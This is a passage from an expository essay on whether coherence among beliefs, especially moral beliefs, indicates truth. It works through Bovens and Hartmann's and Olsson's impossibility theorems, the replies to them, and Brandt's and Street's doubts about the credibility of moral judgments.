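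Measures of coherence can also rank two cases in opposite orders. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, imagine witnesses who report that Mr A and Ms B both attended a party. In the first case, Mr A was 90 per cent likely to go and Ms B tends to avoid him, so she was 60 per cent likely to go if he did and 90 per cent likely otherwise. In the second, Mr A was only 10 per cent likely to go and Ms B likes his company, so she was 50 per cent likely to go if he did and 10 per cent likely otherwise. Hartmann and Trpin think that the reports clearly fit together better in the second case. Shogenji's measure also ranks the second case higher, at 3.6 against 0.95. The Olsson–Glass measure ranks the first case higher, at 0.55 against 0.26, because Mr A and Ms B were more likely to both attend in that case.

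Hartmann and Trpin also point out that the Olsson–Glass score can never rise when someone adds a claim to a set, because the addition cannot make it more likely that all the claims are true, or less likely that at least one is. In the Tweety example, the score falls from 0.02 to 0.01 when Rick mentions the penguin, while Shogenji's score rises from 0.08 to 3.8. Hartmann and Trpin propose a new measure, but there are many others, and philosophers have not agreed on any of them.

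Different measures may therefore give different answers about whether Maya's outlook is more coherent than a rival's. Bovens and Hartmann's theorem and Olsson's do not require choosing a measure, because each covers every measure that uses only the probabilities of the claims and of their combinations.

### What has to be equal

A fair comparison between two sets of beliefs has to hold the reliability of their sources constant, but philosophers disagree about what else to hold constant.

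Shogenji raised the problem with an example, which Olsson discusses in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive* (2001). A very cautious person believes only that some rocks are heavier than others, that some animals sometimes sleep, and that someone somewhere is humming a tune. Her unrelated beliefs are almost certainly all true, while medical science, though highly coherent, almost certainly contains mistakes. The same contrast arises in ethics between someone who believes only that kindness is sometimes good and that promises sometimes matter, and someone with a detailed theory of justice.

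Shogenji thought this comparison unfair because the cautious person's beliefs were much more probable to begin with. He proposed comparing only sets of beliefs whose separate probabilities have the same product. His measure of coherence is the joint probability divided by that product, so the more coherent of two such sets must have the higher joint probability.

Olsson objects that this guarantee covers only the probability of the claims before anyone takes into account that someone believes them. He also thinks that a test of coherence shouldn't hold the claims' separate probabilities constant, because Shogenji's measure depends on them. Similarly, doctors testing a drug for high blood pressure should give all the patients much the same food, but if they are testing a way of life that includes eating habits, keeping everyone on the same diet would remove part of what they are testing. Olsson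 would hold constant only things that can vary independently of coherence, such as the reliability of the sources.

Bovens and Hartmann grant the coherentist more assumptions. They compare only sets of beliefs that have equally reliable sources and the same prior probability of being entirely true. Under these conditions, a set can't come out as more likely to be true merely because it contains fewer or weaker claims.

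### The theorem of Bovens and Hartmann

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider several claims, each reported by a different source. Each source responds only to whether its own claim is true. All of them are equally reliable, so a single number x describes them:

x = P(report if the claim is false) / P(report if the claim is true)

This is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio. Jane, Carl and Rick each had a likelihood ratio of 5, so their x was 0.2. If x were 0, sources would never report a falsehood, and if it were 1, their reports would provide no evidence.

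For three claims, let a₀ be the prior probability that none of them is false, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on up to a₃. Every false claim makes the three reports less likely by a factor of x, just as every false report about Tweety divided the weight of an animal by five. The probability that all three claims are true, given the reports, is therefore

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

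Suppose that Maya and Ben each hold three moral beliefs, which play the part of the reports. Using the numbers in Bovens and Hartmann's example, the prior probabilities are:

| How many of the three beliefs are false | Maya | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Both sets start with a 5 per cent chance of being true throughout. If x is 0.1, the formula gives

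Maya: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.00055) = 0.61

Ben: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.007 + 0.00005) = 0.65

But the order changes if moral judgments are less reliable:

| x | Likelihood ratio of each belief | All of Maya's are true | All of Ben's are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Ben's beliefs are more likely than Maya's to all be true if the likelihood ratio is above 5, and less likely if it is below 5. If moral judgments are reliable, two mistakes out of three are rare, so the main danger is that exactly one belief is false, and this risk is greater for Maya's set. If moral judgments are unreliable, two mistakes are a serious possibility, and Ben's set started with a 70 per cent chance of containing exactly two.

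Any measure that uses only the prior probabilities of the claims gives each set the same score whatever x is. If it ranks Maya's set as more coherent, it is wrong when x is 0.1, because Ben's set is then more probable. If it ranks Ben's set as more coherent, it is wrong when x is 0.5.

The Olsson–Glass measure gives Maya 0.11 and Ben 0.05. If the three beliefs within each set are equally probable, Shogenji's gives Maya 2.2 and Ben 0.7. So Maya's beliefs are more coherent on both measures, but both fail as guides to truth if moral judgments are reliable enough. This is odd for a coherentist, who might have expected coherence to be a safer guide when the judgments are more reliable.

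Sets of two beliefs behave differently when their prior probabilities are equal. Bovens and Hartmann first give an example of two pairs whose order also changes with the reliability of the sources, but one pair has twice the prior probability of the other. When they require equal priors, the pair with the smaller chance of containing exactly one falsehood is always more probable after the reports, however reliable the sources are. This is because, with equal priors, any probability not assigned to "exactly one false" must be assigned to "both false", and the reports are stronger evidence against that. The Olsson–Glass measure ranks such pairs correctly.

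Bovens and Hartmann say that, all else equal, every existing measure of coherence gives the higher score to the pair of beliefs that is more likely to be true, but Shogenji's measure doesn't always do this. Suppose two pairs each start with a 10 per cent chance of being jointly true. In one pair, the beliefs have separate probabilities of 50 and 10 per cent, and in the other both have a probability of 25 per cent. Shogenji's measure gives the unequal pair a score of 2 and the equal pair 1.6. But once independent, equally reliable sources support each belief, the equal pair is always more probable, because it started with a smaller chance of containing exactly one false belief (30 per cent against 40). If each source is twice as likely to support a belief when it is true as when it is false, the equal pair's probability rises to 25 per cent and the unequal pair's to 24 per cent.

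Bovens and Hartmann give a recipe for producing reversals in sets of four or more beliefs. They start with four beliefs that have at least a moderate chance of including exactly two falsehoods. They subtract 0.03 from that chance, then add 0.01 to the chance of exactly one falsehood and 0.02 to the chance of exactly three. The new set is less probable than the old one if the likelihood ratio is above 2 and more probable if it is below 2. Real moral outlooks contain far more than two beliefs, so the lack of reversals in pairs offers little reassurance.

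### Four principles that cannot all hold

Bovens and Hartmann present their result as a conflict between four principles:

- Holism: coherence is a property of sets of beliefs of any size, including sets with several members.
- Probabilism: how coherent a set is depends only on the probabilities of the claims in it and of their combinations.
- Ordering: of any two sets, one is more coherent or they are equally coherent, and if one set is at least as coherent as another, which is at least as coherent as a third, then it is at least as coherent as the third.
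- Separability: the more coherent a set is, the more probable it is given the reports, all else equal.

They compare the conflict to Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem, which shows that no way of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Each of the four principles about coherence also seems reasonable.

Without Holism, people would have to judge each new claim separately, by how well it fits what they already believe. There is no conflict in that case, because if a claim's coherence is its probability given someone's background beliefs, then the more coherent of two claims is always more probable after equally reliable reports. But Lewis and BonJour were interested in beliefs that become believable only when taken together.

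Probabilism makes it possible to calculate coherence, though perhaps not all of it. In a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) notes that coherentists have also counted explanatory connections as part of coherence, which may not reduce to probabilities.

Separability is the greater-probability claim itself. Bovens and Hartmann admit that some things are good only when combined with certain others. Kant, for example, held that cleverness makes a person with a good will better and a person without one worse. But Kant could explain what is special about a good will, and Bovens and Hartmann cannot see what the corresponding explanation would be for coherence. They think Ordering is the weakest of the four, because it may not make sense to compare every set with every other. The replies to the theorem address whether dropping Ordering rescues the link between coherence and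 truth.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that Bovens and Hartmann have proved less than they claim. A measure could give Maya's set and Ben's set the same coherence score, in which case the principle that more coherent sets are more probable would not apply to them. On his view, the example rules out only measures that score the two sets differently.

Whether a tie in coherence helps depends on how the principle is stated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bovens and Hartmann elsewhere require a set that is at least as coherent as another to be at least as probable. Equally coherent sets would then have to be equally probable, but Maya's and Ben's are equally probable only when the likelihood ratio is exactly 5. Olsson's wording allows a tie, but coherence then gives no reason to choose one outlook over the other.

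### Olsson's theorem

Olsson's own theorem concerns the simplest kind of coherence, in which two people say the same thing. Suppose Ben and Chloe both tell Maya that A is true. Each is either truthful, and asserts A if and only if it is true, or is guessing. Maya doesn't know which, but she gives each the same probability r of being truthful, independently of the other and of whether A is true. A guesser asserts A with a probability equal to A's prior probability, h. This reflects Lewis's idea that a false witness is unlikely to hit on an improbable story.

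If A is true, Ben will assert it either because he is truthful or because he guesses it, with probability r + (1 − r)h. If A is false, he will assert it only as a guess, with probability (1 − r)h. The likelihood ratio of his report is the first probability divided by the second, and Chloe's report has the same ratio.

Maya assigns a prior probability of 0.05 to the surprising claim that keeping pets is wrong, and 0.5 to the claim that buying leather is wrong.

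| Claim | Prior | Probability that each person is truthful | Likelihood ratio of each report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.05 | 0.5 | 21 | 0.96 |
| Leather | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Pets | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| Leather | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

If Ben and Chloe are fairly likely to be truthful, Maya should end up more confident in the surprising claim. Two people who were guessing would hardly ever both come up with it, so their agreement is strong evidence that they are not guessing. If they are probably guessing, agreement on the surprising claim is still the stronger evidence, but not strong enough to make up for its low prior probability.

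When two people say exactly the same thing, the content can affect a coherence measure only through its prior probability. Shogenji's measure then equals 1 divided by the prior, so agreement about pets scores 20 and agreement about leather scores 2. That ranking is right when r is 0.5 but wrong when r is 0.1, and the reverse ranking would be wrong when r is 0.5.

Olsson proves that the same thing happens to any measure that gives different scores to different priors. The probability of A after both reports is

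[h + r(1 − h)]² / [h + r²(1 − h)]

For a fixed r, this value is close to 1 when the prior h is tiny. It falls as h increases, reaches its lowest point at h = r/(1 + r), and then rises towards 1 again. The lowest point is at h = 1/3 if r is 0.5, and at about h = 0.09 if r is 0.1. The proof uses the fact that the lowest point moves as r changes.

1. Take two priors below one half, and suppose that a measure gives them different scores.
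2. If the lower prior has the higher score, choose r so small that the lowest point comes before both priors. The probability after the reports is then rising between them, so the more coherent case is less probable.
3. If the higher prior has the higher score, choose r so large that the lowest point comes after both. The probability is then falling between them, and again the more coherent case is less probable.
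4. So a measure that never goes wrong must give the same score to every prior below one half.
5. Suppose that it gives some prior of one half or more a higher score than that. Agreement on a sufficiently improbable claim will be less coherent and yet more probable, since its probability can come as close to 1 as one likes.
6. Suppose instead that it gives that prior a lower score. If r is small enough, the probability at the lowest point is close to 0, so a more coherent case is again less probable.

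A measure can therefore avoid error here only by giving every case of complete agreement the same score, and Olsson calls such a measure uninformative. The Olsson–Glass measure always gives complete agreement a score of 1. But this means that agreement about pets and agreement about leather get the same coherence score, even though their probabilities are 0.35 and 0.60.

It also fails when the number of reports changes. In an example from Olsson, two people watch a die roll and both say that it came up one. On another roll, a hundred people watch, and 99 say that it came up one while the last says that it was one or two. The two people agree completely and score 1, while the hundred score only one half, although their testimony is far better evidence that the die came up one. Olsson thinks that such comparisons are fair because adding a report usually changes a set's coherence, so the number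 of reports isn't a separate factor to hold constant.

The theorem relies on the assumption about guessers. If people who guess asserted every claim with the same probability, say 0.3, however plausible it was, reports about pets and leather would have the same likelihood ratio, and the claim with the higher prior would always remain more probable. People who answer moral questions without thinking may well be more like this, or may just repeat what is customary where they live. But the greater-probability claim is supposed to hold for all credible and independent reports, so Olsson needs only one kind of case in which it fails.

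### How the theorems differ

The two theorems are easy to confuse because each refutes a ranking by varying how reliable people are, but they hold different things constant.

| | Bovens and Hartmann | Olsson |
|---|---|---|
| What people report | Three different claims | One claim, reported twice |
| Prior probability that everything reported is true | The same in both cases | Different |
| What makes the sources equally reliable | The same likelihood ratio | The same probability of being truthful |

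In Olsson's example, the reports about pets and leather come from people who are equally likely to be truthful, yet their likelihood ratios are 21 and 3. Someone who follows Bovens and Hartmann could object that all else is not equal, because the priors differ. Olsson could answer that if he held the prior constant too, there would be no difference in coherence to test, since coherence in his example can depend on nothing else. He concludes that his result and theirs are logically unrelated. His has the advantage that it covers agreement between witnesses, the case from which Lewis and BonJour began. Bovens and Hartmann's is closer to a person's moral outlook, which consists of different beliefs that bear on one another.

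Both theorems concern the claim that the more coherent of any two sets is more likely to be true, all else equal. A single counterexample refutes that claim, however rare counterexamples are. The more coherent of two moral outlooks might still be more probable nearly every time, and learning that a set is coherent might still raise the probability that it is true. Neither theorem gives a reason to prefer the less coherent outlook. Both also assume that the reports are credible and independent, so they don't show whether moral beliefs meet those conditions.

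Lewis thought that the degree of initial credibility of a memory "does not need to be assigned", because enough coherence would make the memories highly probable in any case. The theorems count more strongly against this view, which Olsson points out is more ambitious than the greater-probability claim. Ben and Chloe's agreement about pets is equally coherent whether they are 50 or 10 per cent likely to be truthful, but it makes the claim 96 per cent probable in the first case and 35 per cent in the second.

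A realist who compares whole outlooks has the same difficulty. Maya's three beliefs are more coherent than Ben's on both measures. To find out whether they are also more likely to be true, the realist would have to know whether people are more or less than five times as likely to make a moral judgment when it is true as when it is false.

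## What link between coherence and truth survives the impossibility results?

People still trust coherent accounts in science and everyday life, and the theorems of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson make it puzzling that this works. Some philosophers think the theorems rest on a mistaken view of what must be held fixed to compare sets of beliefs fairly. Others accept the theorems and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth, such as one that holds in most cases.

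### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Bovens and Hartmann held fixed the prior probability that a whole set of claims is true. Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, suggest holding fixed the prior probability of each claim instead. Coherence can then affect how likely the claims are to be true together, as Meijs and Douven think it should.

This rules out the comparison between Maya's three beliefs and Ben's. If the beliefs within each set are equally probable, each of Maya's has a prior probability of 28 per cent and each of Ben's has one of 42 per cent.

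Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample to the greater-probability claim under their condition, but they had no proof that none existed. Under that condition, the claim holds for pairs of beliefs, at least on the Shogenji and Olsson–Glass measures, but fails for sets of three. Each belief in the two sets below has a prior probability of 37 per cent.

| How many of the three beliefs are false | First set | Second set |
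|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Exactly one | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Exactly two | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The second set is more coherent on Shogenji's measure (2.2 against 2.0) and on the Olsson–Glass measure (0.175 against 0.125). But if each belief has a likelihood ratio of 10, the first set is more likely to be entirely true (86 per cent against 80). If the ratio is 2, the second set is slightly more likely to be entirely true (32 per cent against 31).

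A longer list of conditions excludes such cases. Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, defends a list he first proposed in 2008. For sets of the same size, he adopts Shogenji's condition that the claims' separate probabilities have the same product. He also holds fixed the probability that a source reports a claim if it is true, and the probability of receiving the whole set of reports. Bayes' theorem then gives him the result he wants:

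P(all true | reports) = P(all true) × P(reports | all true) / P(reports)

His conditions fix every term on the right except P(all true). Shogenji's condition already makes that term higher for whichever set is more coherent on Shogenji's measure, so that set is also more probable after the reports.

Stefan Schubert objected that these conditions leave no room for coherence to vary. Schupbach replies with a counterexample. Two unrelated claims each have a prior probability of 50 per cent, and each source reports its claim with probability 0.75 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false. In a second case, the claims have priors of 29 and 87 per cent, and each makes the other less likely, so the chance that both are true is 17 per cent instead of 25. The two cases have the same product of priors and the same chance of receiving both reports. But Shogenji's coherence score falls from 1 to 0.68, and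 the probability that both claims are true, given the reports, falls from 56 to 38 per cent.

Coherence can therefore vary, but only because the priors of the two claims moved far apart. If each claim's prior were fixed, Schubert would be right about pairs. Claims that support each other tend to be true together, so their sources tend to report them together, and any gain in coherence would make the pair of reports more likely.

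Olsson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism, worries that each added condition makes it easier to link coherence to truth, until the link holds by definition. Schupbach's result comes close to this, because under his conditions the greater-probability claim means only that sets more likely to be true before the reports are also more likely to be true after them.

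Olsson's own rule, that a fair test holds fixed only what can vary independently of coherence, also has problems. Schupbach imagines researchers who want to know whether diet affects lung cancer. Smoking influences what people eat, so Olsson's rule would forbid them to control for it, but without that control their study would be worthless. Controlling for everything possible is no better. Researchers who ask whether depression affects body weight should not hold diet fixed, because depression may change weight by changing what people eat. Schupbach thinks the right principle lies somewhere between these extremes but admits he has not found it.

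Meijs and Douven also question how the theorems define reliability. It could instead mean only how often a source reports a claim when the claim is true, and they think it is an open question whether the theorems would then still hold. But by that definition, someone who condemned every action would be a perfectly reliable judge of wrongness.

Huemer has challenged the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. Olsson replies that the coherence of witnesses' stories was always supposed to depend on what the witnesses say, and that a theory without this idea would lose most of its interest.

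### Sets that cannot be compared

Bovens and Hartmann themselves gave up the assumption that coherence ranks every pair of sets, and proposed a partial ordering instead. When two sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true, one is more coherent only if it is at least as probable as the other at every level of reliability, and more probable at some. Whether Maya's set or Ben's is more probable depends on whether the likelihood ratio is above or below 5, so neither set is more coherent than the other.

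For pairs of claims with different priors, the ordering uses the probability that both claims are true and the probability that exactly one is. A pair becomes more coherent if the first probability rises and the second falls, or if both fall but the second falls by a larger proportion. If both rise and the first rises by a larger proportion, the ordering does not rank the pairs.

Meijs and Douven thought this last result was wrong. In one of their examples, the first pair of claims has a 1 per cent chance of both being true and a 38 per cent chance of exactly one being true. The second pair, for which the chances are 26 and 48 per cent, seems plainly more coherent.

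Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *Coherence and the Role of Specificity*, share that intuition but keep their ordering. They compare the ordering to a test of economic inequality, which ranks one income distribution as more equal than another only if every poorest fraction of the population, such as the poorest tenth or the poorest half, gets at least as large a share of the total. Incomes of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 look more equal than incomes of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 12, but the test cannot rank them because the two richest people in the second group have the same income.

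In Meijs and Douven's example, the opposing consideration is specificity. If two people each mark 10 squares on a 100-square map and share one, the overlap is a little surprising. If each marks 80, they must share at least 60. The first pair looks less coherent but makes more specific claims. Bovens and Hartmann think this is enough to prevent ranking the pairs by coherence, though not enough to change anyone's intuition.

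A requirement that every consideration point the same way becomes very hard to meet as sets of claims grow. In a comparable test, Hartmann and Trpin generated 10,000 random probability distributions for each size of set. They counted the distributions in which the claims supported one another in every group within the set, or undermined one another in every group. They found 2,400 for sets of three claims, 227 for four, nine for five and none for six.

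The partial ordering makes the greater-probability claim true for sets with equal priors, but only because Bovens and Hartmann defined the ordering using the probabilities it is meant to predict. It also gives little help in choosing between two large moral outlooks, which are likely to differ in many ways.

### Learning that an outlook is coherent

Roche does without comparisons and defends the raised-probability claim. He argues that when his outside observer learns that Maya's whole outlook is coherent, the observer should become more confident in her belief that eating pork is wrong:

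1. Support runs in both directions. If the truth of Maya's belief makes it more likely that her outlook is coherent, then the coherence of her outlook makes it more likely that the belief is true.
2. If the belief is true, it is more likely that all her beliefs are true, because she has avoided one possible mistake.
3. If all her beliefs are true, they are consistent. So the truth of the belief makes consistency more likely.
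4. A coherent outlook has to be consistent. So the truth of the belief makes coherence more likely too.

The last two steps need an extra assumption, because one claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. For example, learning that a card is a heart makes it more likely to be red, and learning that a card is red makes it more likely to be a diamond, but no heart is a diamond. Roche uses a condition under which the first claim does support the third. For the third step, the condition requires that if Maya has at least one false belief, learning that she is right about pork does not make her outlook less likely to be consistent. The fourth step needs a similar assumption about coherence among consistent outlooks.

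The effect can be very small. Suppose Maya's belief about pork has a probability of 50 per cent, there is a 10 per cent chance that all her beliefs are true, and a wholly true outlook is five times as likely to be coherent as any other. Learning that her outlook is coherent raises the probability of the belief to 64 per cent. But nobody with thousands of beliefs has a 10 per cent chance of being right about them all. If the chance is one in a thousand, the probability rises only to 50.2 per cent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roche thinks coherentists should not take much comfort from his result.

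Coherence can even count against a belief if the extra assumptions fail. Caligula's moral beliefs fit together because they err in the same direction, and one true belief about cruelty would conflict with the rest. Maya's outlook has, as before, a 10 per cent chance of being wholly true. If wholly true outlooks are ten times as likely to be coherent as those that are right about pork but wrong about something else, and outlooks that are wrong about pork are four times as likely to be coherent as the partly true ones, then learning that Maya's outlook is coherent lowers the probability of her belief about pork from 50 to 41 per cent. Someone who suspects that moral beliefs are systematically mistaken has reason to expect this pattern, but Roche's observer has no particular reason to, knowing nothing about how Maya forms her beliefs.

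### Coherence as a sign of something else

Olsson and Schubert found in 2007 that coherence can indicate that sources are reliable even when it is a poor guide to whether their claims are true. Ben and Chloe's agreement about pets and leather can illustrate this. As before, each is either truthful or guessing, and both tell Maya the same thing.

| Claim | Prior | Ben truthful, before | Ben truthful, after | Claim true, after |
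|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping pets is wrong | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Buying leather is wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Keeping pets is wrong | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Buying leather is wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Agreement about pets is stronger evidence that Ben is truthful, however likely that was to begin with. Shogenji's measure also scores this agreement as more coherent, so its ranking of the two cases matches how strongly each supports Ben's reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schubert later proved that no coherence measure does this in every kind of case.

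If Maya learns that Ben is a good judge, she has reason to trust him on other moral questions too. But the example assumes that everyone is either truthful or guessing. If Ben and Chloe might instead have grown up in a sect that condemns keeping pets, their agreement would also make that upbringing more probable, and the upbringing would give Maya no reason to trust them about anything else.

Coherence among pieces of evidence may also indicate how strongly each piece supports a hypothesis. Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, studies a model in which the probability of a hypothesis depends only on its prior and on how strongly each piece of evidence supports it. Coherence has no effect of its own in this model, but more coherent evidence tends to go with a more probable hypothesis because strong support for the hypothesis produces both.

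Suppose Maya is 50 per cent confident that it is wrong to cause animals serious pain, and two of her judgments about cases bear on this principle independently. If she would make each judgment with probability 0.6 if the principle were true and 0.4 if it were false, the two judgments score 1.04 on Shogenji's measure and together raise her confidence to 69 per cent. If the figures are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1.64 and her confidence rises to 99 per cent.

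Anyone who already knew how strong each judgment was would learn nothing more from their coherence. Maya doesn't know this, so she could learn something from the coherence of her judgments if she can rule out other explanations for it. Shogenji concludes that his explanation defeats coherentism, since all the support comes from the individual pieces of evidence. A realist could accept that conclusion and still use coherence as a clue to how strong the evidence is.

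Lydia McGrew proposed in 2016 that philosophers should stop asking how well the contents of reports fit one another and ask how well the evidence fits together in support of a further hypothesis. A fingerprint, a debt and a false alibi have little to do with each other until a detective considers whether a particular suspect is the murderer. If the items together make his guilt more probable, and each contributes to that effect, then their coherence in this sense favours the truth of the hypothesis. People do something similar in reflective equilibrium when they defend a principle by pointing to the many verdicts it explains. McGrew's account applies to those verdicts only if they are evidence for the principle, which a moral sceptic denies.

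### What holds in most cases

Staffan Angere used computer simulations to find out how often a more coherent set is less probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more coherent set was also more probable in most cases on almost all the established measures. In *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, Angere (2007) argues that coherence can be a fallible indication of probability, and that it is one on several measures.

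A rule of thumb that usually works is still worth having. *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere, 2008) compares possible measures of coherence by how useful they are for assigning probabilities when people have only partial knowledge. When people know very little, all the measures it considers do about equally well, including the prior probability that all the claims are true, which hardly anyone regards as a measure of coherence. In those conditions, someone who knew the prior would gain little by also calculating coherence.

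Hartmann and Trpin remove the influence of the prior by holding it fixed. They also change the question to how well a coherence score separates sets of claims that are all true from sets that contain a falsehood. They tested four measures based on overlap, including the Olsson–Glass measure and a new one of their own. The new measure divides the Olsson–Glass score by what it would be if the claims were unrelated but individually just as probable. For Maya's earlier claims about pigs and dogs, the Olsson–Glass score was 0.69. It would have been 0.375 if the claims had been unrelated, so the new measure gives 1.8.

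Each simulated case works as follows:

1. The computer creates between 5 and 100 possible worlds and gives them random probabilities.
2. For each claim, it picks at random the worlds in which the claim is true. It does the same for a matching piece of evidence.
3. It keeps the case only if every claim is more probable when its piece of evidence is true than when it is false.
4. It picks the actual world at random from those in which all the evidence is true.
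5. It checks whether all the claims are true in the actual world, and calculates how coherent they are.

The sets contained two to seven claims, and the prior probability that all of them were true was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Hartmann and Trpin ran the cases in batches of 100 and used logistic regression to score how well each measure separated true sets from false ones. The score can be read as the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen true set above a randomly chosen false one, so a perfect measure would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5.

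All four measures did better than chance. Their scores, averaged over all set sizes and priors, were between roughly 0.56 and 0.72. Even at the top of that range, a measure would rank the false set higher more than a quarter of the time. The measures did not differ significantly for sets of two to four claims. For larger sets, the new measure and a more complicated one by Jakob Koscholke, Michael Schippers and Alexander Stegmann were clearly better than the other two.

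The lower scores may also be less impressive than they look. If Hartmann and Trpin scored the regression on the same 100 cases they had fitted it to, a useless measure would average about 0.55 instead of 0.5. In any one batch, either high or low coherence would go with truth by chance, and the regression would fit whichever pattern appeared.

The results depend on the third step. Hartmann and Trpin point out that fairy tales are highly coherent but have no connection to reality, so they added the evidence condition to supply that connection. In their example, "Mary has a little lamb" is more probable given the true evidence that Mary lives on a farm, even if she keeps some other animal. A claim that meets the condition may be false, but something true always counts in its favour. The simulations therefore test how well coherence picks out the truth among claims that already have some connection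 with it. Hartmann and Trpin conclude that coherence is likely to be the best available guide when true evidence supports the claims but more direct evidence is lacking. A realist who wanted to apply this to ethics would have to say what true evidence makes moral beliefs more probable.

Trpin has since studied, with Justin, what happens when people use coherence to decide which evidence to accept. Their *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* begins with two episodes from physics. In 2011 an experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists doubted the result because it clashed with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable. The other episode began with Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly off because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters got better results but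 played down those that differed from his, and the correction took decades.

In Trpin and Justin's simulations, agents tried to learn how probable certain events were, such as rain and wet grass, by observing them repeatedly. Some agents accepted every observation, while others rejected observations that would make their beliefs less coherent. Rejecting these observations made agents more accurate when a large share of the evidence was erroneous, but less accurate when there were few errors or when the evidence was biased in one direction.

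People who use reflective equilibrium filter their judgments in a similar way. When a judgment about a case clashes with Maya's principles, she may dismiss it as a lapse. If her moral judgments contain many random slips, dismissing such judgments will tend to make her more accurate. But if the same bias has shaped her principles and most of her judgments, the judgment that doesn't fit may be correct.

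## Are moral beliefs credible and independent enough for their coherence to count?

Whether Maya should trust her principles or the judgment that clashes with them depends on where they came from. Most arguments that coherence supports moral beliefs assume that moral judgments have some initial credibility and are reasonably independent of one another. Both assumptions are much harder to check for moral judgments than for witnesses, because a court can test witnesses' eyesight and find out whether they have talked to each other.

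### Brandt's objection

In 1979 the utilitarian philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium takes credibility for granted. He argued that greater coherence makes a system of beliefs better justified only if some of the beliefs are credible for a reason other than their coherence, such as that they report observations, and that being sure of a moral belief is not such a reason. "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" he asked, in a passage Knight quotes in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Knight does not take Brandt to mean that moral beliefs are all false. On one reading, Brandt's point is that believing a moral claim is no evidence for it, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of one.

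Norman Daniels replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He admits that two standard ways of showing that judgments are credible don't work for moral judgments. The first, used by eighteenth-century philosophers, credits people with a special moral faculty, which modern defenders of reflective equilibrium reject as mysterious. The second compares moral judgments to scientific observations, which scientists also discard when they conflict with a good theory. But scientists can explain why observations are generally reliable, and nobody has an accepted explanation of why moral judgments would be. Daniels suggests it may be too early to demand one. He adds that people also trust their judgments in mathematics and logic without a causal explanation of why they are reliable.

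He also argues that Brandt's own method has the same problem. Brandt wanted people to choose moral principles using only desires that survive full exposure to facts and logic, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. But the society that shaped people's moral judgments also shaped their desires, and facts and logic alone cannot remove its influence. This is a fair criticism of Brandt's alternative, but it doesn't make moral judgments any more credible, because both methods could have unreliable starting points.

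As Cloos (2009) describes in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, Daniels had taken a different view in 1979. He argued that rightness and wrongness are not simple properties that people observe, so the fact that moral judgments don't work like observation reports is no objection to them. Daniel Little replied in 1984 that the difference matters, because the way perception works gives us reason to think that most observations are correct, whereas accidents of family, religion and schooling strongly influence moral judgments. Even someone who agrees with Daniels about observation seems to need an answer to Little, because evidence of any kind has to be more likely if the claim it supports is true. Daniels later acknowledged that it would be good to have satisfactory credentials for considered judgments.

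Knight argues that considered moral judgments have at least a little credibility. Nobody can be certain that moral realism is true, and on some rival theories a moral claim is true because people believe it, or would believe it on reflection. If such a theory might be right, a considered judgment is some evidence for its content. Suppose Maya gives a theory of this kind a 5 per cent chance, and thinks that otherwise her judgment is no better than a coin toss. If she starts out 50 per cent confident in a claim, her judgment that it is true has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. But all of this credibility comes from the possibility that realism is false, so realists can't use it to defend realism.

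Knight also suggests that if realism is true, people may get closer to the truth by removing distortions such as ignorance and self-interest from their judgments. That would work only if the remaining judgments already responded to moral facts.

### Street's argument as a claim about likelihood

Brandt asked for a reason to think that moral judgments are credible. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a reason to think that they are not if moral realism is true. She argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. In very different cultures, people judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return favours, and that people who deliberately do harm deserve punishment. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. Chimpanzees seem to have simple versions of some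 of these attitudes, since they tend to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered judgments about killing children would presumably be different.

Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative. If they are roughly right, realists have to explain how the selective pressures that shaped our values are related to the independent moral truth. If there is no relation, evolution could have led us to that truth only by luck, as wind and tides might carry an unsteered boat to Bermuda.

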